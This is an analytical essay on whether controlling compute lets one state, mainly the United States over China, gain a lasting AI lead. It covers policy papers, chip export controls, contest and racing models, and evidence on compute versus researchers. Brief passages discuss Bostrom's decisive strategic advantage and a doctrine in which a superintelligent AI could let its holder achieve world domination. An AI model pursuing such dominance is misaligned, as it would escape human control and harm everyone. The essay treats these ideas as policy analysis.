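# Whether control over compute gives one state a durable lead in AI

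## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Many strategists in the United States think it will decide the country's AI competition with China. The chips that supply it are scarce, a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the best ones, and governments can block their sale. Some writers go much further and conclude from these facts that the state that controls compute can gain a lead in AI that its rivals will not close, and can turn that lead into lasting economic or military supremacy.

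Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out one of the fullest current versions of the argument in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI, and argues that talent, data and better algorithms also matter but are useless without enough compute. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If Washington closes those routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" at the frontier, meaning among the most capable existing models. It puts the current lead at several months or more.

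Anthropic stands to gain from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese labs for customers, and it asks the US government to cut those labs' access to chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Tarun Chhabra, speaking for the company in the ChinaTalk policy podcast interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, said openly that American hardware should not help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or "compete with U.S. companies". The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's estimate of what a crackdown would achieve needs support from people who don't sell models.

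In *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project defends its scenario for AI development up to 2028. It grants that China has superb researchers, strong companies and a large advantage in energy, but concludes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". The American lead it expects is much shorter than the one Anthropic describes. Using figures for 2024 and 2025, it forecasts that China will trail by three to six months through 2028, assuming the United States keeps enforcing its chip restrictions poorly. It expects a strong American lead lasting to 2035 and beyond with strict enforcement, and a slight lead that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 without it. The group says it would be happiest if the two countries agreed to stop racing.

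Milder versions of the argument are common in Washington. In a statement from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Janet Egan called compute "the most effective U.S. lever to shape the global AI landscape", which is a much weaker claim than supremacy, and added that the country could not rely on restrictions alone.

### What compute does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model performs well. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the process in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They then had a model with around 175 billion parameters repeatedly predict the next word,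 while the computer corrected the parameters. After days of training on high-performance machines, the model could write some passages that 88 percent of readers found convincingly human.

Training makes the model, and inference runs the finished model for users or tasks. Both use specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Data centres house thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, their cooling and the wiring that lets them work together on one problem.

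Analysts measure compute either in operations (FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic) or in chips. They convert different types of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The number of operations a chip performs depends on how long it runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold for the largest models at 10²⁶ operations (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 chips working together would need about a month. Smuggled chips therefore change very little in small numbers but might change a lot in large ones.

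Inference needs far fewer operations per answer than training a model does, but demand for it is continuous and grows when models think for longer. In an example from ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a model that used to answer in one second now takes ten, during which nobody else can use its chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that labs also spend compute on research experiments, generating artificial training data and refining models after the main training run. A country short of chips has to choose between testing new ideas, training its next model and running its current one.

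### The five premises

The full argument is a chain of five premises. "Bloc" here means a state and the allies whose compute and supply chain it can count on.

1. Compute, more than human ingenuity, limits how fast AI improves.
2. One bloc can hold most of the compute and deny it to another.
3. The resulting compute gap (the ratio of one bloc's compute to the other's) produces a capability lead: the follower's best model matches the leader's best only some months later.
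4. The leading bloc can convert its capability lead into economic or military supremacy.
5. It completes the conversion before the lead erodes.

Anthropic never lists these premises, but its paper contains a version of each. The first three are explicit. For the fourth, the company expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and attract allies, whose markets then strengthen the lead. For the fifth, it imagines the United States releasing models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030, while democracies write the rules. But it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and it concedes that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by adopting slightly weaker models faster in its economy and security services. If that is possible, the fourth premise could be false even if the first three are true.

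An argument of this kind is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). A government might still reasonably restrict chip sales if it accepts only the first three premises, or even if it thinks all five together are unlikely to hold, given the stakes. But people often treat evidence for the early premises as evidence for the conclusion.

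IAPS argues that compute, like oil and steel capacity, is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful both economically and militarily. Those properties support the first two premises and make the fourth more plausible. They don't bear on the fifth, because a resource can have all of them and still give only a temporary advantage, as oil did for the Allies against Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

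Gupta and Reddie, at the University of California, Berkeley, dispute a middle step of the argument. In their view, American policy shifted from the claim that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research to the different claim that compute measures military danger. They cite as a counterexample the Ukrainian military, which runs models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware and at scale. If much of AI's military value lies in systems like these, a lead at the frontier gives less military advantage than the fourth premise requires.

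### How long is "durable"?

People who accept every step of the argument can still mean different things by a lasting lead, partly because the phrase covers both how many months the follower is behind and how long the lead lasts. A rival could stay three months behind for a decade, or start two years behind and catch up in a year.

In the weakest sense, a lead is durable if the leader releases its next model before the follower has matched its previous one. Labs release frontier models every few months, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), so a lead of half a year could be durable in this sense. Such a lead would be very valuable to a company selling the better model, but it would not by itself give one state power over another.

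A stronger sense requires a lead long enough to act on, which depends on the action. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A few months' head start is therefore useful for repairing software, but re-equipping an army takes years. Buchanan has this middle sense in mind in a January 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, when he says the best defence of building a compute lead over China is that it "buys us time". He adds that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

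In the strongest sense, a durable lead produces the advantages that prolong it, so the gap would hold or widen even if the leader stopped denying chips to anyone. Amadori and colleagues find this belief at the centre of what they call the dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI systems do most AI research, progress compounds and whoever gets there first pulls steadily further ahead. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has modelled how a lead could sustain itself economically, with the deployment of better AI paying for more hardware and better technology. Anthropic's paper also relies on the strongest sense, arguing that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms and thus "a durable lead in AI itself". An earlier Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from press coverage, went further, saying that companies that trained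 the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have barely begun, but in May 2026 Anthropic described Chinese labs as not far behind.

The fifth premise requires at least the middle sense. A claim of permanent supremacy requires the strongest sense, unless the leader uses a temporary lead to do something irreversible.

### From Bostrom to the chip controls

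The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme form of that irreversible outcome. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A state could be far richer and better armed than every rival and still fall short of this standard. Bostrom was also concerned with what a superintelligent AI, or the project that built one, might do, and his definition does not mention chips or export licences. Later writers applied the idea to states. In the dominance doctrine, the first country to build a superintelligent AI could disable its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk to itself.

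The part of the argument about chips came from Buchanan (2019), who told the US Senate's banking committee that government attempts to control the export of computer code are "usually futile", and then turned to computing power. His 2020 paper for CSET gave data, algorithms and computing power their popular name, the "AI triad", and summarised how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power offers governments more leverage than the other two. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that come from very few factories, and officials can license and inspect their shipment. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and neglected compute, "a powerful point of leverage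 between nations".

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this became a conviction because of research on scaling laws, which found that models improve predictably as developers add compute. He singles out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic. In 2021 Buchanan joined the White House along with a few people who thought as he did, including Chhabra, who later spoke for Anthropic, and Chris McGuire. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire recalls the group's theory that the scaling laws would hold and that computing power would matter far more than it had. Anthropic, which now argues the thesis most fully, therefore shares both research and personnel with the policy it defends. This overlap may mean that the people who understood the technology first were also the first to see its strategic importance. It also means that agreement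 between Anthropic and former officials is not independent evidence for the thesis.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given that September, Sullivan named computing-related technologies as one of three families of technology that would be particularly important over the coming decade. Buchanan remembers the speech for its aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. Buchanan maintains that the rules made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence,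 meaning AI that can do most of what people do. The public case for the rules depended on chips being militarily useful and possible to withhold, not on a self-sustaining lead or world domination.

### Two blocs, ten to one

To test the premises, suppose bloc A has ten million H100-equivalents and bloc B has one million, a compute gap of ten. This ratio is favorable to the argument. Anthropic cites an estimate of about eleven to one if the United States tightens its controls, while AI Futures Project put the American advantage over China at about five to one in 2024.

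If state A has ten times as much compute as state B and equally good software, A can put ten times as many operations into a training run of the same length. It could instead finish B's run in roughly a tenth of the time, or run ten times as many copies of a model of the same size, but it cannot do all of these at full scale at once. Ten times the compute also does not imply a model ten times as capable or a lead of any particular number of months.

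National totals can also mislead, because each model comes from a single project. If A's chips are spread evenly over five rival companies and B pools everything it has, A's largest project has two million chips to B's one million, so the gap is twofold rather than tenfold. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world's compute in one national effort while the leading American company holds 15 to 20 percent, which is why a fivefold national advantage gives the United States a lead of only three to six months.

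The argument could fail at any of its premises. B's researchers might find algorithms that need a tenth of the operations for the same result. B might rent A's chips through a third country, or learn to make its own. Ten times the compute might give A a lead of weeks rather than years. A might have the better model but barely use it, while B installs a slightly worse one throughout its factories and command posts. Or A might use its model well but need five years to turn its lead into supremacy, when the lead lasts only two years.

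## Why scarce compute would make states race

A competition becomes a race when the first to arrive wins something that the second can't get by arriving later. Patents work this way, because the second inventor gets nothing. An AI lead would too, if its holder could use it to write the rules of trade or disarm a rival before the rival caught up. In most technologies, countries compete without treating being first as decisive. If bloc B's factories get a better machine tool a year after bloc A's, A earns extra profit for a year and then both have the tool. A tenfold compute gap therefore does not by itself give the two blocs a reason to race.

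Scarce compute intensifies the race because only one bloc can use a given chip, while both can use the same training method. Suppose the world makes ten million chips and each bloc would normally get five million. If A's factories make an extra million for A, it leads by 6 to 5, a ratio of 1.2. If A instead stops a million chips from reaching B and leaves them in a warehouse, it leads by 5 to 4, a ratio of 1.25. If it also buys the blocked chips, it leads by 6 to 4. A state that cares about its position relative to a rival therefore gains at least as much from denying chips as from acquiring them, although one that only wants better medicine or faster growth gains nothing from the chips in the warehouse.

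Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model national AI power. Each country can add to its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, or degrade its adversary's supply of them. The model is a causal diagram with no numbers yet, so it can't show which choice works better. It also assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power, which is part of what the full argument has to prove.

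### How much to spend on winning

Economists have a standard model of such rivalry, called a contest. Blocs A and B bid for a prize worth V, the difference between winning the lead and losing it. Neither gets its money back, and each bloc's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A's expected gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x

A keeps adding money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. B does the same. Since the blocs are equal, they spend the same amount, and the condition reduces to x = V/4. If V is 100, each spends 25. Each then wins half the time, the same as if each had spent 1, but together they have spent 50, half the value of the prize.

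Very little spending is enough to start the escalation. If B spends 1, A does best by spending 9. B's best reply to 9 is 21, and A's best reply to 21 is just under 25.

Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject this view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), partly because one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The contest supports this point because, although each bloc always has some reason to compete, how hard it should compete depends on what it expects the other to do.

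V also depends on how long the lead lasts. If both blocs expect the lead to keep only a tenth of its value, the prize is worth 10 and each spends 2.5, even though their chips and engineers are the same as before. Each bloc spends according to how long it expects the lead to last, even if it is wrong. If the lead is really worth 10 but both blocs think it is worth 100, each spends 25 on an even chance of 10 and loses 20 on average.

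Spending on the race reaches its full level only if both sides hold that belief. Suppose A values the prize at 100 and B at 10, and each knows the other's view. A then spends about 8.3 and B about 0.8, and A wins ten times out of eleven. If B also valued the prize at 100, A would spend about three times as much.

The same model can include chip controls. If A halves the number of chips B gets for its money, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, and each bloc spends about 22. Doubling the chips A gets for its own money has the same effect.

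### Paying for speed with safety

In this contest, racing costs only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can also sacrifice safety to win. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

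A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, the teams' abilities differ widely and cutting corners seldom changes the winner.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the probability that the winner's AI works and e is what the team gains if that AI is its own. But each of n equal teams already wins 1/n of the time, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams,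 full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team expects to win less often and so loses less by making its own victory riskier.

At full enmity, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
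|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins when it has many rivals.

More surprisingly, information also adds danger in the 2013 model, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. This result depends on the set-up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. Governments should probably not conclude from the 2013 model that ignorance of a rival's progress is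 safe.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. The second team could overtake only by being even more reckless than the leader, and a wide enough margin makes that not worth the risk. The leader's safety equals the margin divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth of the possible precautions, and one ahead by 0.5 takes half. This result is probably the best safety argument for a large compute gap, and it resembles Buchanan's view that a lead provides time.

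But the model leaves out compute. Its teams get their capability by luck, so they can't buy chips or deny them to rivals, and a team that has fallen behind can't respond to being denied them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the game is also static and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Because the game has one winner and no later round in which a loser could catch up, it assumes a durable lead and can't be evidence for one.

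Anyone who doubts that leads last can set e lower, because a rival's success matters less to a team that can match it within months. With two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, and µ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe moves earned more and brought faster progress, but made a player more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. If governments behave the same way, denying chips to a rival could make the leader more careful and the rival less careful. But governments may well behave differently, since a player in an experiment risks far less and doesn't have to answer to generals or voters.

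### Is China in the same race?

These models assume that the competitors want the same prize. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the United States and China do. In his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not their goal. He added that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to AGI mattered.

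According to Chan, China is running several other races. One is to make models cheaper to run. Chinese labs build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and they store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Another is to get their models widely adopted. Many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models. Developers now download more Chinese models than American ones from the sharing site Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. China also wants to put AI in physical machines, where it can draw on its electronics factories. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

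In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, likewise describes China as competing "on a different axis". It cites a 2025 plan from China's State Council for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it calls these targets vague and difficult to quantify. Still, a government with such aims has less reason to fear a few months' delay at the frontier, so it would put a lower value on V in the contest.

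Chan attributes China's path partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. Rhodium Group says American export controls encouraged it, and that China "has not abandoned the frontier race". In a July memo to employees, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI reaffirmed the lab's commitment to AGI, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI.

China's current focus on cheap deployment could mean that it cares little about the frontier, or that it badly wants to lead but can't get the chips. In either case, its policy would look the same unless it had enough compute to choose.

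Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs wrote *The Great AI Game* (2026) in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry. Despite its subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", the paper argues that there are two contests. Späth thinks most states can meet their needs with other countries' models and should bargain over the terms of their dependence. For the United States and China, he thinks AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" and that the loss from being second compounds.

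Späth offers little evidence that a lead compounds. His figures suggest that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in three to six months, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. That pattern helps China as well as the smaller states he has in mind, though he warns that it comes from the recent past and may not continue.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks Americans persuaded themselves to race. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he traces the chip controls to two groups. Researchers worried about AI safety, among them Bostrom and contributors to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, pointed out that governments could restrict hardware. Policymakers in Washington, meanwhile, had taken up the idea of chokepoints, steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can cut off a rival's access.

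Triolo says that the two ideas merged around 2021 and 2022, and that a concern about anyone misusing AI became a policy against China. He points to the influence of CSET, whose former staff took posts in the Biden administration and whose major donors include Open Philanthropy, a funder from the effective altruism movement. He also notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

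The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true, and people who worried early about powerful AI may also have been right about chips. Triolo's stronger point is that the race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each side's belief that the other is ahead matters more than which side is ahead. Spending in the contest climbs from 1 to nearly 25 in this way. He is less convincing when he plays down the military side by saying that the companies behind China's most advanced models have little or no link to its armed forces. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. They can run an open-weight model without any link to the company that made it.

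### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against politicians and companies that want to drop safety rules to beat a rival. He says their case for racing depends on a "durable lead assumption" that a temporary burst of speed can become a gap which rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri disputes this assumption. Its defenders argue that few competitors can afford data centres that cost billions of dollars, that export controls preserve the gap in hardware, and that customers who have built one company's AI into their systems find it expensive to switch.

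Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against this. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri thinks AI spreads quickly because it keeps getting cheaper, companies publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

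The figures exaggerate the convergence. The best models were already scoring close to the maximum on MMLU, so a follower that kept improving was bound to close the gap. The figures also stop in early 2025. In April 2026 Chan still placed the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and Späth reports that the capability gap between closed and open-weight models widened between 2024 and 2025. But a lead of several months is far from a durable lead in the strongest sense, and China has stayed that close despite having much less compute.

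Abiri also concedes that a short lead might be worth the sacrifice if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or breakthroughs in defence. His evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that a lead would sustain itself, and less relevant to whether a state could use a lead before losing it.

### Planning for what a rival could do

People who accept this evidence about China's aims can still argue that intentions change, and that a government must plan for what a rival could do. China's intentions are also hard to read, and Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer them from public statements and successive versions of the rules. Some of those statements sound like calls to race. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master high-end chips. Chan compares China's drive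 for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. The chips that run models for factories can also support frontier work, so if China built enough of them, it could change its goal without rebuilding its industry.

I think this reply is right that it's dangerous to rely on a rival's current strategy. Washington would be reckless to assume that China will never try to lead just because it can't today. But preparing for the worst can also leave a state worse off. Suppose A values the lead at 100 and has to set its budget without knowing whether B will spend 25 or 0.8. If A spends 8.3 and B spends 25, A ends up about 8 worse off than if it had guessed correctly. If A spends 25 and B spends only 0.8, A ends up about 11 worse off. In this example, A loses slightly more by wrongly assuming the worst, even before counting any effect on B's plans.

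There would probably be an effect, because Beijing can apply the same rule to the United States. In a January 2025 order, the US president promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a Chinese planner who ignored those words and looked only at capabilities would still see far more compute on the American side. Since V is the difference between winning and losing, the race can reach its full cost even if neither government seeks supremacy, as long as each fears that the other's lead would last.

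## Whether compute or human ingenuity sets the pace

The first premise holds that compute, more than human ingenuity, limits how fast AI improves. Its defenders usually begin with scaling laws, the research that convinced Buchanan. As Gupta and Reddie recount, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu described such laws, and OpenAI extended them to Transformers, the design behind current language models. A typical scaling law has the form

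loss = floor + k × C^(−α)

Loss falls with training compute roughly as loss = floor + kC^(−α). Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, the floor is the part that no amount of training removes, C is training compute, and k and α are constants. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured α at 0.093 for small Transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 19 percent of what remains. The returns diminish, but a lab that can pay for the compute can roughly predict how much loss will fall, whereas nobody can schedule a good idea.

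A scaling law describes what happens when the training method stays the same, but methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Better methods would have produced a gain of about 0.3 points a year without any growth in compute, so by this estimate ingenuity accounts for slightly more than half of the progress. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points for the contribution of better methods.

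OpenAI has also shown that a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run. It used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. This weakens the argument that compute sets the pace of AI progress because bigger training runs make better models. The better argument is that researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

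### Testing ideas takes chips

A researcher who thinks of a new training method can't tell whether it works until someone trains models with it, and results from small models can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes him and adds that the reverse also happens. Training a model to reason at length would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2, but it became very important for later models.

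Labs' budgets fit this account. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, cites evidence from several labs that puts the research share at about 80 percent, with a wide margin of error.

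But many important ideas took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could repeat all their reported experiments in little more than a day.

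Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and would like limits on compute to work, so this conclusion goes against his hopes. But his figures leave out failed experiments, the follow-up work that showed an idea still held at a larger scale, and everything that closed labs such as OpenAI don't publish.

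The compute needed to develop a typical innovation is also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, or a month on 1,000 H100s. Bloc B could run a thousand such projects at once if it used its million chips for nothing else, and bloc A could run ten thousand. Both could still do research, but A could tolerate many more failed projects.

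### How many researchers replace a chip

How much this hurts B depends on whether researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by designing better experiments or guessing more accurately which ones to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily one input can replace another. A common production function, which assumes the same elasticity at every scale, gives research output Y as

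Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is compute for research, L is the number of researchers, and the coefficients of one half give both inputs equal weight. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(C × L). Compute, researchers and output are measured relative to A's, so all three equal 1 for A, and B has C = 0.1.

| Elasticity σ | B's output with as many researchers as A | Researchers B needs to match A |
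|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% of A's | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 24% | No number is enough; the ceiling is 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough; the ceiling is 20% |

At an elasticity of 2, B matches A when ½√0.1 + ½√L = 1, which gives L ≈ 2.8. Hiring that many people would be hard but perhaps possible for a large country with good universities. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/C + ½/L). With C = 0.1 the first term is 5, so B's output stays below a fifth of A's however many people B hires, because they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Below an elasticity of about 0.77, B cannot catch up by hiring.

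Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. For comparison, the post cites a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. If that value held for AI research, B's output would stay below half of A's permanently.

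A commenter on Davidson's post gives a reason to doubt such low elasticities. The compute available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, while the human labour devoted to frontier research has grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago. If both inputs started at the same level and labour grew ten-thousandfold, the last ten-thousandfold increase in compute would have no more than doubled research output, and it's hard to believe that labs would have paid for it. But experiments have also become larger. If a useful test in 2025 took vastly more operations than one in 2012, much of the extra compute was needed just to keep the number of useful tests from falling.

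### Opposite answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which is the percentage by which a lab's compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A lab that can easily replace people with chips has a high elasticity, because it buys many more chips per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each lab's staff, wages, compute and the price it paid for compute.

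Whitfill and Wu first measured compute in raw operations and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, B would need only about 2.5 times as many researchers as A. When they instead measured compute in experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

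The two measures of compute lead to contradictory conclusions because their prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Over those years, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a single operation fell steeply compared with wages, so on the first measure labs seem to have replaced people with something cheaper. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. On the second measure, then, labs spent more of their budgets on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

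Both estimates are fragile. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The error would be harmless if the true ratio were different but constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be, in their words, "badly wrong". The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way, and B would then need about 24 times as many researchers.

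The second measure is nonetheless closer to how researchers like Paino describe their work. Whitfill and Wu also point out that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw operations were the right measure. The evidence comes from four firms and some rough guesses, so it only weakly suggests that compute and researchers are hard to substitute for each other in frontier research.

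B can also match A on the second measure, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, if it settles for models a tenth the size of A's. But those experiments would be near B's own frontier rather than A's.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how many times less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, all of about three or four times a year. Newer estimates are higher and vary much more.

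Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. They first measured how much capability extra compute adds on its own by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same method. They then attributed the rest of the yearly improvement to better methods. They had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the estimated yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the family.

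In December 2025 Scher, a MIRI researcher, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* how quickly the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score was falling. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and his judgement-weighted average was close to 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, so one commenter called the method unreliable. Scher himself expects a rate of about 20-fold.

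| Estimate | Saving per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Not given | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Best guess for all training |
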